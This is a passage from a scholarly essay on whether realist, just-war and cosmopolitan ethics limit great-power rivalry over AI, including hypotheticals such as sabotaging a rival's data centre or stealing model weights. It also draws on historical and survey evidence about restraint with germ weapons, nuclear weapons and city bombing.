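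Delay can be reckless too. If missiles were likely to arrive next week and the fault was minor, an official who held the system back only to avoid personal guilt would be putting her convictions ahead of her soldiers' safety. Hegseth was therefore right to compare the danger of delay with the danger of imperfect alignment. But he compared them for the whole department at once, and a responsible official would need estimates for the particular system she was deciding on.

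### Can prudence set its own limits?

Hendrickson defends realism but grants that prudence cannot determine what a leader should aim for. Prudence requires caution but is compatible with any purpose that has a chance of success. A government could prudently use AI to track a religious minority by introducing the system slowly, avoiding provoking sanctions and checking that the cameras rarely misidentified anyone. To condemn that programme, a critic has to appeal to something other than prudence.

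Realists usually aim for the security and independence of the state. Hendrickson compares two older ways of combining this aim with duties to others. Montesquieu said that nations should do one another the most good in peace, and the least harm in war, that their true interests allow. Alexander Hamilton instead made justice the limit, wanting nations to follow their interests "as far as justice and good faith permit". Hendrickson thinks most realists reason like Montesquieu, and that Hamilton's formula, taken literally, is inconsistent with realism, because realists have normally let a state break faith when its survival is at stake.

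In *Middle-Ground Ethics*, Nardin makes a more basic objection. He is writing about the English School, a group of scholars that included Bull, and about recent political theorists who call themselves realists. He says that attempts to find a middle way between idealism and realism often end in a compromise between "morality" and "reality", as if moral considerations were not real and interests were never illusory. He argues that such a compromise is incoherent unless someone explains how an interest can cancel an obligation.

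Both halves of Nardin's complaint apply to AI. The duty not to shoot down an airliner is as real as a rival's drones, and an official may be wrong to think that a three-month lead is in her country's interest. Nardin adds that realists overlook law, which gives officials reasons that come from neither morality nor interest. If a statute requires a safety review before a weapon enters service, the official has to carry it out even when she judges it better to skip it. He also judges law itself by whether it protects each person from being used against their will for someone else's purposes.

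A realist can answer that Morgenthau always treated morality as real. According to Lebow, Morgenthau thought that moral rules describe part of how states behave, as well as how they should. He thought that people have both a conscience and a desire for power, so the conflict between them is part of reality. The realist can add that law offers limited help where governments have not yet agreed on any, as with the largest AI training runs. Hendrickson's realism suspends moral and legal restraints only in an emergency.

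These are good replies, but they do not provide the explanation Nardin asks for. Morgenthau tells leaders to minimise wrongdoing without saying how much of it a given interest can justify. Weber would say that no ethics can supply a rule for this. That may be true, but without a rule, much is left to the judgement of officials who have a stake in the answer.

An ethic of consequences still forbids pointless cruelty, gambling at bad odds and an official's failure to investigate dangers. It also forbids a race that is likely to kill the people it is supposed to protect. But it cannot rule out a terrible act that would probably prevent something worse. Hendrickson calls the destruction of a city a moral enormity, yet he thinks the first atomic bomb probably saved more lives than it took, and that refusing even to consider the consequences of not dropping it would also have been frightening.

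Morgenthau himself wanted firmer limits than this. He wrote that political ethics judges actions by their consequences, but Lebow finds that he also dismissed the claim that the end justifies the means, because nobody can know the long-term results of an act. He thought some moral rules put "an absolute barrier" in a state's way. The two positions are hard to combine, and Lebow calls part of Morgenthau's discussion of ethics confusing.

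Suppose a spy chief could delay a rival's dangerous AI project by kidnapping the chief engineer's children and returning them unharmed a year later. If the plan would probably work and the delay would probably save many lives, an ethic of consequences might well justify it. A realist who still refuses is relying on a rule that does not come from prudence, about what nobody may do to a child.

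## Just-war and cosmopolitan limits on rivalry short of war

A critic who tells realists that moral limits bind states should be able to name some that apply when two great powers compete over AI without fighting. The rule against kidnapping an engineer's children is easy to state, but other limits are harder to identify. Just-war theorists such as Walzer set moral conditions on going to war and on conduct in war. Cosmopolitans such as Beitz hold that individual people everywhere, not states, are the basic objects of moral concern. Neither Walzer nor Beitz was writing about an AI race, so anyone who applies their principles to one has to extend them.

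### Criteria made for war

Just-war theorists differ in detail, but most accept conditions like these:

- *Just cause:* the war must answer a grave wrong, normally an armed attack.
- *Right intention:* leaders must fight for that cause and not use it as cover for another aim, such as seizing a rival's oil fields.
- *Last resort:* they must first try any milder measure that might reasonably work.
- *Proportionality:* the harm they do must not outweigh the good they can expect.
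- *Discrimination:* soldiers may attack military targets but may not deliberately attack civilians.

In *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*, the philosopher Cécile Fabre adds that a war must have a reasonable chance of success. She allows war only in response to military aggression that infringes people's fundamental rights.

Most of what Washington and Beijing do to each other in AI isn't war. Building a data centre kills nobody, so a government doesn't have to treat it as a last resort. But the reasons behind the just-war criteria also apply to lesser harms. A landlord needs little justification to knock on a noisy tenant's door and ask him to turn down his music. He needs a better reason to cut off the tenant's electricity, he should knock first, and he may not cut off the whole building. Similarly, a government that puts pressure on a rival has to justify its cause, consider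 its alternatives and take account of bystanders, and it needs a stronger justification as the harm grows.

### Preparing for a war that may never come

Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that international law covers the start and conduct of wars but largely neglects what governments do beforehand. He points out that designers of AI weapons build legal interpretations and value judgements into the software long before a battle. A designer might decide that a targeting screen turns green when the system calculates a 70 per cent chance that the target is a soldier. Operators then learn to approve green targets. If the system kills farmers in a war five years later, the designer's decision may have mattered more than any operator's.

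Philosophers call the ethics of such preparation *jus ante bellum*, or justice before war. Harry van der Linden's *Just Military Preparedness (Jus ante Bellum)* (2010) proposed six principles for it and concluded that the United States satisfied none of them. One requires a country to organise its forces only for just causes, which he limits to protecting people from massive violations of their rights by armed violence. Another requires it to balance security against goods such as education and health. His earlier article, *Barack Obama, Resort to Force, and U.S. Military Hegemony* (2009), argues that seeking military dominance makes a country less able to use force justly.

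If he is right, a government should not want an AI lead large enough to dictate to everyone else, however good its intentions. But he is partly predicting how dominant states behave, and a realist can answer that a dominant state may also deter wars. His principle about purpose is easier to defend, because a government can often prepare to protect people without preparing to dominate them. A government that uses AI to find flaws in its own power grid is preparing to protect people. Using AI to track every submarine in a rival's nuclear force looks much more like preparing to dominate, although the government may call it defensive.

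Ned Dobos, writing on OUPblog, goes further and doubts that states should keep armed forces at all. He compares an army with a gun in the home. The owner might use it justly against an intruder, but a relative might turn it on the family, or a stray bullet might hit a neighbour. He notes that armies have carried out 232 successful coups in 94 countries since 1950, and that a frightened rival may attack a country because of its forces. Governments that have paid for an army also tend to find uses for it.

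Fabre takes these costs seriously but thinks they vary from country to country. She imagines a man who can't swim but could easily learn, and who can foresee that a child may fall into a pond. If he doesn't learn, he can't save the child, but he was wrong not to prepare. Similarly, citizens who can foresee an attack on one another, or on people abroad, may have a duty to prepare for it. Realists should welcome this argument, because it gives a government a moral reason to develop some AI weapons. But Fabre also argues that nobody may prepare in a way that burdens third parties more than they can reasonably be expected to bear, a limit many realists leave out.

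Regan and Davidovic (2023) apply just-war thinking to AI most directly in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, where they derive two duties from the idea of just preparation. Before deploying an AI weapon, a state must test it rigorously and review whether it can comply with international law. The state must also develop such weapons in ways that make a security dilemma less likely, so that other states do not rush out untested weapons. This second duty makes a government partly responsible for how other states see its programme. A defence ministry might meet it by publishing its testing rules, or by inviting foreign officers to watch a trial in which operators order the weapon to stop.

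### Who would enforce such rules?

In *Jus Ante Bellum*, Wertheimer doubts that principles of this kind belong in just-war theory. He tentatively suggests that a just-war rule should be one that most states might eventually accept, along with penalties for breaking it, and that the best test is whether potential enemies could agree to it. The ban on torturing prisoners passes because each side gains when the other complies, but van der Linden's rule about balancing security against health fails. Wertheimer agrees that America gives security far too much weight, but he can't see how a world court could decide the proper balance for a nation.

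This is a good objection to writing the rule into a treaty, but a government that severely underfunds its hospitals to pay for AI weapons may still be acting wrongly. Wertheimer himself says that leaving a moral principle out of just-war theory doesn't make it less important. His test is also useful for AI. Washington and Beijing could both accept a rule that no AI system may launch nuclear weapons by itself, because each would be safer if the other obeyed it, but neither would accept a rule that the other must always stay ahead.

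A realist will say that unenforced rules penalise whoever keeps them. If American engineers test a weapon for six months and Chinese engineers test theirs for one, their caution puts the Americans at a disadvantage. Fabre's account of duty allows for this, because what a government must do to protect people depends partly on how heavy the burden would be. Beitz considers the same complaint from rich countries that do not want to help poor ones without assurance that other rich countries will do their share. He replies that the obligation still holds, and that the lack of assurance is a reason to build the rules into institutions that can exclude cheats. Countries could, for example, share research on AI safety only with governments that let inspectors check their testing records. That might work for civilian models, whose makers want foreign customers and partners. It would do much less to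 restrain a secret weapons programme, which can do without foreign customers and partners.

### Force short of war

Some measures lie between preparation and war. In a 2006 preface, Walzer discusses how the United States and its allies contained Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They enforced an embargo, United Nations inspectors looked for forbidden weapons, and American and allied aircraft patrolled zones where Iraq could not fly. Lawyers classify embargoes at sea and strikes on anti-aircraft sites as acts of war, but Walzer thinks it is common sense to distinguish them from an invasion. He argues that containment stopped Iraq from developing weapons and made the 2003 war unnecessary.

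He therefore calls for a theory of just and unjust force short of war, *jus ad vim*, which would be more permissive than the theory of war. He still considers preventive war wrong, but thinks "preventive force" can be right against a brutal regime that has been aggressive or murderous before and may be so again. The publisher's description of *Limited Force and the Fight for the Just War Tradition* mentions the danger that states may resort to arms more often when they can do so on a small scale. Wertheimer calls such measures ways for a state to get what it wants by harming another people, and warns that they can start the fight they were supposed to prevent.

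An American official might use Walzer's argument to justify secretly corrupting a Chinese training run, citing Beijing's repression of the Uyghurs and its threats against Taiwan. A Chinese official could claim the same permission by citing the American invasion of Iraq, which Walzer condemned. Walzer also relaxes the rules for force short of war because it lacks war's "unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences". This was a fair assumption about patrols over Iraq, a weak country, but the analogy fails because nobody can be nearly as confident that an attack on a nuclear power's most valuable laboratory would stay small.

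### Pre-emption, prevention and a rival's data centre

A pre-emptive strike is a response to an attack that an enemy is about to launch, while a preventive war is meant to stop a rival from becoming strong enough to be dangerous later. Bombing a rival's AI project because it might succeed in two years would be preventive.

The idea of preventive war is old. Walzer quotes the English philosopher Francis Bacon, who advised rulers to watch that no neighbour "overgrow" them by gaining land or trade, and who thought that a just fear was cause enough for war. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against that, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have not fought a nuclear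 war since. One case proves little, but it shows that a shift in power does not always lead to the attack that people feared.

Walzer reduces the usual argument for preventive war to two claims: the balance of power protects the liberty of nations, so it is worth some sacrifice to defend, and fighting early requires less sacrifice than fighting late. He notes that the argument could be answered on its own terms, since power shifts constantly and states that accepted the argument would fight one fruitless war after another. Dipert disputes that answer, using game-theory simulations to argue that letting all nations adopt policies of preventive war would not lead to more wars than forbidding such policies.

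Even if Dipert is right, Walzer's main objection still holds, because it does not depend on the number of wars. He objects that a country fighting a preventive war kills soldiers who might never have become a danger to it. His example is the War of the Spanish Succession. In 1700 the dying king of Spain left his throne to a grandson of Louis XIV of France, and Britain and its allies went to war to prevent a union of the two kingdoms. The jurist Vattel, who had thought such fears could justify war, conceded that their policy later appeared "too suspicious". Walzer says the British should have made a closer alliance with Austria and waited to see what Louis did.

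In the 1840s Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, held that a state could strike first only if the need was instant and overwhelming and left no time for deliberation. Walzer is more permissive. He allows a first strike when a state faces a "sufficient threat", which has three parts: an evident intention to injure, active preparation that makes the intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thinks Israel met this test in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops on Israel's border, expelled United Nations forces and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and President Nasser had announced that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel.

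An ordinary AI race would not meet Walzer's standard for a justified first strike. He says that leaders' boasts do not count as threats, and neither does the military preparation typical of an arms race, "unless it violates some formally or tacitly agreed-upon limit". A Chinese laboratory that trains the largest model in history therefore gives Washington no right to bomb it, even if a minister boasts that the model will make China supreme. The exception gives cautious governments a reason to agree on limits. If China and the United States had signed a training cap, a secret run above it would be a much clearer warning than the same run is today. Even then, Washington could not justify bombing without evidence that Beijing intended an attack and that nothing milder would work.

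Realists object that criteria as vague as "sufficient threat" let a state do whatever it wants. Walzer admits that the phrase is vague, but it still distinguishes between cases, since Israel's in 1967 satisfies all three parts and Britain's in 1701 does not. Bad governments can misuse the language of just war, as they can any moral language, but in *Michael Walzer Responds* Walzer calls that "an argument for critical use, not for no use". Vagueness is a more serious problem when he later permits preventive force, because a government can always find something aggressive in a rival's past.

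A stronger objection is that AI may move too fast for Walzer's test. If a model could improve itself into a decisive weapon within a week, a state that waited for evidence of hostile intent might wait until it could no longer defend itself. Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power suggest that a defender would usually have longer. If Fearon is wrong, Walzer is asking governments to accept a real danger to avoid killing people over a threat that does not exist, and a realist may reasonably think that is too much to ask.

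The test also fits loss of control badly. Walzer says that, natural disasters aside, people can be threatened only by someone who means to harm them. A laboratory about to release an uncontrollable system by accident does not intend to hurt anyone, so it does not meet the first part of his test, however dangerous the system is.

### Persons before states

Beitz ends his book by calling his own view cosmopolitan, meaning that state boundaries have "a merely derivative significance" because states are arrangements through which people pursue their aims and have no aims of their own in the way that people do. In his 1999 afterword, he explains that a cosmopolitan holds only that anyone who defends a policy or an institution must consider impartially the claims of each person it affects. He distinguishes this moral view from two others that people confuse with it, so a cosmopolitan need not want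 a world government or love strangers as much as her own family or country.

Fabre reaches a similar position through the ethics of war. She thinks a people's collective rights to govern itself and keep its territory matter because they serve the autonomy and well-being of its individual members. She therefore says that a bloodless invasion, in which the invaders would not kill anyone even if people resisted, would not justify a war. But she adds that real invaders almost always back their invasions with lethal threats.

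A realist can accept that a state exists for its people and still say that it exists only for them. Cosmopolitans reply that whatever makes an American's life worth protecting is also true of a life in Lagos or Chengdu. If Americans may complain when a Chinese laboratory exposes them to a dangerous system, people in Lagos may complain when an American laboratory does the same.

A government that gives weight to foreign lives does not have to give up its lead or disarm. It does have to be able to justify the risks it imposes to the people who bear them, and sometimes it can. A navy could tell the sailors on foreign merchant ships that its new AI collision-avoidance system might occasionally fail, but that the old one failed twice as often. It could not justify the risk to them by saying that it wanted the system in service before a rival's parade.

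### May a community put its own survival first?

Walzer and Beitz agree that realists are wrong to exempt states from morality, but disagree about the moral value of states. Walzer calls self-defence the "primary and indisputable right of any political community, merely because it is there", though he thinks a government that rules violently against its people's will may lose this right. He thinks outsiders should respect the common life that a state's citizens have built over generations, even if they judge its institutions unjust.

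Beitz answers that this argument works only under two conditions. The community's members must broadly agree about what their political traditions mean and how much they matter, and their institutions must fit those traditions. Where a government jails half the country for disagreeing with it, outsiders who leave it alone are not clearly respecting anyone's way of life. When both conditions hold and the regime still abuses people, he admits there is no clear way to resolve the conflict.

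A cosmopolitan can be less restrained than a just-war theorist. If an alliance of democracies gained a great lead in AI and considered using it to overthrow an authoritarian rival, Walzer would object that regime change is not by itself a just cause. Beitz does not object in principle to interfering with an unjust regime. He would object if it was doubtful that the interference would end the abuses, and in a nuclear-armed country of 1.4 billion people that would certainly be doubtful.

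The disagreement between Walzer and Fabre matters most when a country can protect its independence only by endangering foreigners' lives. Suppose a country can stay independent only by deploying an AI defence system with a one in a hundred chance of killing 100,000 people in neighbouring neutral states. If it loses its independence, a foreign power will run its government but kill almost nobody. Walzer meant his supreme emergency exception for threats close to Nazism, so an ordinary conquest would probably not qualify, but he gives a community's independence great weight in its own right. Fabre values independence for what it does for the citizens who would lose it, and she counts the neighbours' lives fully against it. Both might forbid the deployment, but Walzer could call the loss of independence grave while knowing less about how the citizens would fare under foreign rule.

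### Five acts

The table shows how both schools, and a prudent realist, would probably judge five things a government might do to a rival before any war.

| Act | Just-war view | Cosmopolitan view | Prudence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outspend the rival | Permitted, unless the aim is to dominate | Permitted, if outsiders do not bear serious risks | Wise until it alarms the rival more than it protects |
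| Restrict chip exports | Permitted for a defensive aim, with care for civilians | Needs a reason that outweighs ordinary users' losses | Depends on whether the controls work |
| Steal model weights | Depends on purpose and method | Depends on whether it makes people safer | Tempting, but it may speed up the race |
| Sabotage a data centre | Bombing is wrong without a sufficient threat | Hard to justify, unless the project endangers everyone | Usually too dangerous against a nuclear power |
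| Cut safety tests to keep a lead | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong at bad odds, but not always |

Outspending a rival causes the least disagreement. It uses no force, and Walzer does not regard an arms race as a threat. The main dissent within just-war thinking is Van der Linden's objection to dominance as the purpose of the spending. A prudent realist has a similar worry, because the rival will judge the programme by what it could do.

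Chip controls are a harder case because nobody has a general right to buy another country's chips, yet the controls hurt many people who threaten no one. Walzer defends the containment of Iraq, but he notes that the embargo also reduced supplies of food and medicine, and says a smarter one should have been possible. By that standard, Washington should try to deny chips to weapons laboratories while letting hospitals buy what they need to read scans. But a chip can be moved from a hospital to a laboratory, so officials may be unable to avoid harming some patients. They would then have to show that the military danger is serious enough to justify that harm, which they could not do if the real aim was to protect American firms. Hendrycks and colleagues also want controls that keep advanced chips from terrorists. That aim would pass Wertheimer's test, because Beijing has as much to fear from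 terrorists as Washington does.

Beitz separates the sceptical realism he rejects from what he calls "heuristic" realism, which is practical advice about how good principles go wrong. He draws one such lesson from Kennan's history of American diplomacy. Before the Second World War, Washington demanded that Japan respect China's borders but would not enforce the demand, so it earned Japan's hostility and gained nothing. Export controls that smugglers easily evade could have the same result, and a cosmopolitan has as much reason as a realist to avoid them.

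Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. Neither school has a settled rule against stealing them. Lubin treats intelligence as one of four kinds of preparation for war, along with developing arms, training troops and placing forces or malware in advance, and finds that the law regulates all four too little. The purpose of the theft matters a good deal. A spy who copies a rival's model so that engineers can check whether it would attack a power grid may make everyone safer, including the rival's citizens. If her government instead puts the copy into its own missiles, the theft has created a second dangerous system. The method matters too, since she might bribe a willing engineer or blackmail a frightened one. Theft also carries a practical risk, because a laboratory that expects it may hurry to use its model before the thief can.

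The verdicts differ most on sabotage, and counting foreign lives can make it look better as well as worse. In a hypothetical case, a rival's project has a one in a thousand chance of killing 200 million people worldwide, 4 per cent of them in the country considering an attack. Sabotage would reduce that risk by a tenth. It would also kill 20 technicians and carry a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills a million people, half of them in the attacking country.

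| Whose deaths count | Expected deaths prevented | Expected deaths caused |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 20,000 | 10,020 |
| Only the attacking country's | 800 | 5,000 |

A realist who cares only about his own country should leave the data centre alone, while someone who simply added up lives would attack it. Most cosmopolitans would not simply add up lives, because the 20 technicians have rights, and Fabre allows killing only in response to aggression that violates rights. A cosmopolitan who favoured the attack would have to argue that exposing the whole world to such a risk without its consent violates rights, and perhaps that the technicians share responsibility. Walzer's test rules out the bombing because the rival does not intend to injure anyone. All of them should first ask the rival to stop, and should prefer a method that kills nobody, such as corrupting the training run. The calculation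 also depends heavily on guessed figures. If the chance of war is 3 per cent rather than 1, even the person who adds up lives should not attack.

Just-war theory and cosmopolitanism both oppose cutting safety tests to keep a lead. Regan and Davidovic's first duty forbids deploying an untested weapon, and their second forbids starting a contest in which both sides skip their tests. A cosmopolitan objects that people abroad would bear a risk so that another country could keep its rank. Prudence alone does not guarantee the same conclusion, because the president with the three-month lead could rationally skip the tests if she cared only about Americans and feared a Chinese victory enough.

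## Evidence: have moral limits restrained rival powers?

History provides a test of the prediction thesis, which is that states will not observe moral limits when they seek an advantage. Some governments facing powerful rivals have given up weapons or methods they could have used. It is usually clear what they did, but much harder to find out why.

### How to recognise moral restraint

A government may leave a weapon unused because its leaders think using it is wrong, because the weapon is not very useful, or because the enemy would reply in kind. Restraint alone is therefore not enough to show that moral limits were the cause.

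Three kinds of evidence help separate these motives. If leaders gave up a weapon that their own generals wanted, it is harder to argue that the weapon was useless. If they kept to a limit after a rival broke it, or when the rival could not retaliate, fear is a weaker explanation. And if they made moral arguments in diaries or secret meetings, those arguments probably weren't meant for the public.

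None of these is proof. Officials also try to impress their colleagues, so what they say to each other may not reflect their real reasons. A moral belief that everyone shares may never come up, so it can be missing from cabinet minutes even if it ruled out some options.

Morality can also work indirectly. A president with no scruples may hold back because voters or allies would be horrified. She acts out of self-interest, but restraint serves her interests only because other people have moral beliefs. This still counts against the prediction thesis, which is about what states do, whatever their leaders' motives.

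### Germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The American programme dated from the Second World War and had produced weapons ready for use. Nixon (1969) also supported the principles of a British draft treaty banning biological warfare. He extended the American ban to toxins in February 1970, and the military destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

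The decision easily passes one of the three tests, because Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. It does less well on the test of how much the United States gave up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some offensive capability, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for an immediate review of the programme, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified papers. Germs act slowly and can drift back over the side that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying privately that if anyone used germs against the United States, the country would reply with nuclear weapons.

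The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, gave another self-interested reason. He argued that germ weapons might one day be cheap enough for poor countries to make, so the United States would be foolish to show everyone how. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) describes both such calculations and public anger over chemical warfare in Vietnam and over a 1968 accident that killed thousands of sheep near an army test site in Utah.

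Nixon treated chemical weapons differently on the same day. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the formal record of the decision, he kept a chemical arsenal to deter other countries and retaliate if deterrence failed. The difference makes more sense if he thought chemical weapons still had a military use. If moral disgust had been his main motive, he would have had trouble explaining why nerve gas was acceptable.

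The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States that year, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States would give up biological weapons.

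The prediction thesis fits Soviet behaviour but not American behaviour afterwards. By 1984 the Reagan administration was publicly accusing Moscow of keeping an offensive germ weapons programme. It did not restart its own, although it did resume making chemical weapons in 1987. A realist can reply that germ weapons would have added little to the American arsenal in 1984, just as in 1969. That is probably the main reason the United States held back, so the case shows only that a great power can keep a limit its rival is breaking when doing so gives up little military advantage.

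### Nuclear weapons since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Deterrence can explain why Washington and Moscow did not attack each other, but it explains less well why nuclear powers accepted stalemate or defeat against countries without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that a moral prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons developed after Hiroshima and became part of how Americans saw themselves. She accepts that deterrence mattered too. She relies largely on what American leaders said in private about Japan, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War.

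In July 1948, when no other country had the atomic bomb, President Truman privately told advisers that it was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. David Lilienthal, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the remark in his diary.

President Eisenhower had fewer doubts about using the atomic bomb. At a National Security Council meeting on 31 March 1953, during the Korean War, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was limiting them. They seem to have worried mostly about public and allied opinion, so the moral belief that restrained them was mainly other people's. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, had already flown to Washington in alarm after Truman told reporters in November 1950 that he was considering using the bomb in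 Korea.

Critics think Tannenwald overstates the prohibition's strength. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), prefers the word "tradition" because leaders have kept open the option of first use. He argues that they have held back mainly because breaking the tradition would harm their reputation and other interests. In May 1953, Eisenhower accepted in principle a plan to widen the Korean War with atomic weapons if the armistice talks failed. The talks succeeded that July, so nobody knows whether he would have carried out the plan.

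The critics can also point to military reasons for restraint. In 1967, scientists who studied tactical nuclear weapons for the Pentagon concluded that the weapons would achieve little in Vietnam. Enemy troops were dispersed in the jungle, while American bases would be large, crowded targets if the Soviet Union or China supplied the other side with similar weapons. The scientists said almost nothing about ethics, but some later explained that they opposed using the bomb and had chosen the arguments most likely to persuade the military. If so, even a private document that discusses only risks and benefits may have been written for moral reasons.

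The evidence is consistent with a moral limit that made nuclear weapons harder to use but did not rule them out. Truman's diary remark and Eisenhower's frustration are hard to explain if morality had no effect, but no president has had to choose between breaking the nuclear taboo and losing a war that threatened the country's survival.

Nuclear history may be a poor guide to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that apply lessons from nuclear history to AI. She notes, among other differences, that AI has uses throughout the economy and is harder to detect. A taboo also requires that everyone can see when it is broken. The whole world would know if a state used a nuclear weapon, but outsiders may never learn whether an AI system or an officer chose a target. Hatz also reports an argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible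 only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from it, as realists would expect.

### City bombing in the Second World War

On 1 September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the countries at war not to bomb civilians from the air. Britain, France and Germany all agreed. British bomber crews at first had orders to attack only military targets, and they spent much of that winter dropping leaflets.

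The agreement did not last. Germany bombed Warsaw heavily that September and destroyed the centre of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940. The next day the British cabinet allowed raids on industry in the Ruhr. By the end of that summer, both London and Berlin were under attack. In August 1941 a British official, David Butt, studied photographs from night raids and found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The head of the air force clarified in a note the next day that crews should aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or factories.

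In July 1943 British raids on Hamburg killed nearly 40,000 people. American commanders in Europe had preferred precise daytime attacks, but on the night of 9 March 1945 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000.

Realists have a strong case here. In 1941 Britain was fighting for its survival, had no army on the continent, and could not hit anything much smaller than a city at night. Keeping to the limit it had publicly accepted would have meant hardly attacking Germany at all, so it gave up that limit. Walzer thinks this early period may have been a supreme emergency. But the heaviest bombing came later, when Britain was no longer in danger of defeat, so survival cannot explain all of it.

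Jeffrey Legro offers a different explanation in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He compared bombing, submarine warfare and poison gas, and found that restraint depended heavily on how each military organisation expected to fight. The Royal Air Force had built itself around the bomber, so its commanders turned to bombing when the war went badly, whereas no army was as committed to gas.

In July 1944 Churchill asked his chiefs of staff whether Britain should use gas against Germany, and told them it was absurd to consider morality on the subject. He argued that everyone had used gas in the previous war, when people thought it wrong to bomb open cities, so moral opinion on these matters changed like the length of women's skirts. His planners advised against using gas, partly because Germany would retaliate. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not "make head against the parsons and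 the warriors at the same time". The military objections probably mattered more, but Churchill still had to take account of people who held the moral objection, even though he despised it.

The British government also kept telling the public that its bombers aimed at military targets. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, objected in 1943 and wanted ministers to say openly that the aim was to destroy German cities, but they refused. The moral limit on bombing civilians no longer protected anyone in Hamburg, but ministers still thought that many voters believed in it. The limit regained some force after the war, and in 1977 a protocol to the Geneva Conventions banned bombardment that treats a whole city as one target.

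### Would the public hold leaders back?

Eisenhower and Churchill both had to consider public opinion. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how firmly the public holds these limits. A representative sample of Americans read a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, and the president could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear missiles. The researchers varied how likely each strike was to succeed.

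Sagan and Valentino followed this with *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), for which the polling company YouGov surveyed Americans in July 2015. In the survey's hypothetical scenario, Iran has attacked an American aircraft carrier and the United States has invaded. The president can continue the invasion to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

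| Experiment | What respondents read | Preferred the nuclear strike, or the bombing of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2013 | Both strikes have a 90% chance of success | 19% |
| Syria, 2013 | Nuclear 90%, conventional 70% | 39% |
| Syria, 2013 | Nuclear 90%, conventional 45% | 51% |
| Iran, 2017 | Nuclear strike kills 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Iran, 2017 | Nuclear strike kills 2 million civilians | 48% |
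| Iran, 2017 | Conventional bombing kills 100,000 civilians | 67% |

In the first experiment, most people avoided nuclear weapons when the alternative worked equally well, and about half chose them when they worked twice as well. Those who opposed the nuclear strike mostly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow. In the second experiment, raising the number of dead civilians from 100,000 to 2 million lowered support by only 8 percentage points. The 11-point gap between the nuclear and conventional versions suggests that some people object to nuclear weapons as such, but too few to stop a president who wanted to use one.

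Later studies support parts of this and complicate others. *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found no strong taboo in any of the four countries. *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), by Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, repeated the question about bombing an Iranian city and added questions about ethics and law. It found that most Americans think targeting civilians is wrong, and that support for the bombing falls when people have to think about whether it is legal. A survey that offers two options and mentions no objections may therefore make the public look more ruthless than it would be after a real debate.

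Leaders may also be more cautious than voters. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Reid Pauly (2018) studied the records of 26 war games that American officials and experts played during the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. War games are hypothetical, as opinion polls are, but these players knew much more about the weapons than the people polled.

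### Do people think like realists?

Realists often attribute ruthless policy to fear and uncertainty. Joshua Kertzer and Kathleen McGraw tested this explanation in *Folk Realism* (2012). They first measured how strongly ordinary people already held realist beliefs, such as that states cannot trust one another. In a laboratory experiment, they then gave participants more or less information about a foreign conflict. If realists are right about human psychology, participants with less information should have become more realist. They found that many effects depended on whether participants were realists to begin with, and that fear mattered less than the theory suggests. People brought different assumptions to the same uncertain situation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that anarchy leads everyone to the same conclusions.

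In *See No Evil, Speak No Evil?* (2022), Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy argue that people developed moral judgement because it helped them recognise whom to fear, and so survive in dangerous conditions without a government. Their computer analysis of large collections of text found that people use words for threat and harm in similar contexts to words for immorality. They also ran a survey experiment in Russia and analysed surveys of the Chinese public, and found that people in both countries relied heavily on moral judgements when deciding how threatening another state was.

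Rathbun and Pomeroy's research is good evidence that people still apply morality when they think about foreign policy, but it doesn't show that morality makes them gentler. An American who thinks the Chinese government is wicked may be more willing to cut corners to beat it, and a Chinese citizen may feel the same about Washington. Morgenthau assumed this when he warned against crusades. The moral judgements that would restrain a government are about its own conduct, and Rathbun and Pomeroy mostly studied judgements about the conduct of others.

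### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

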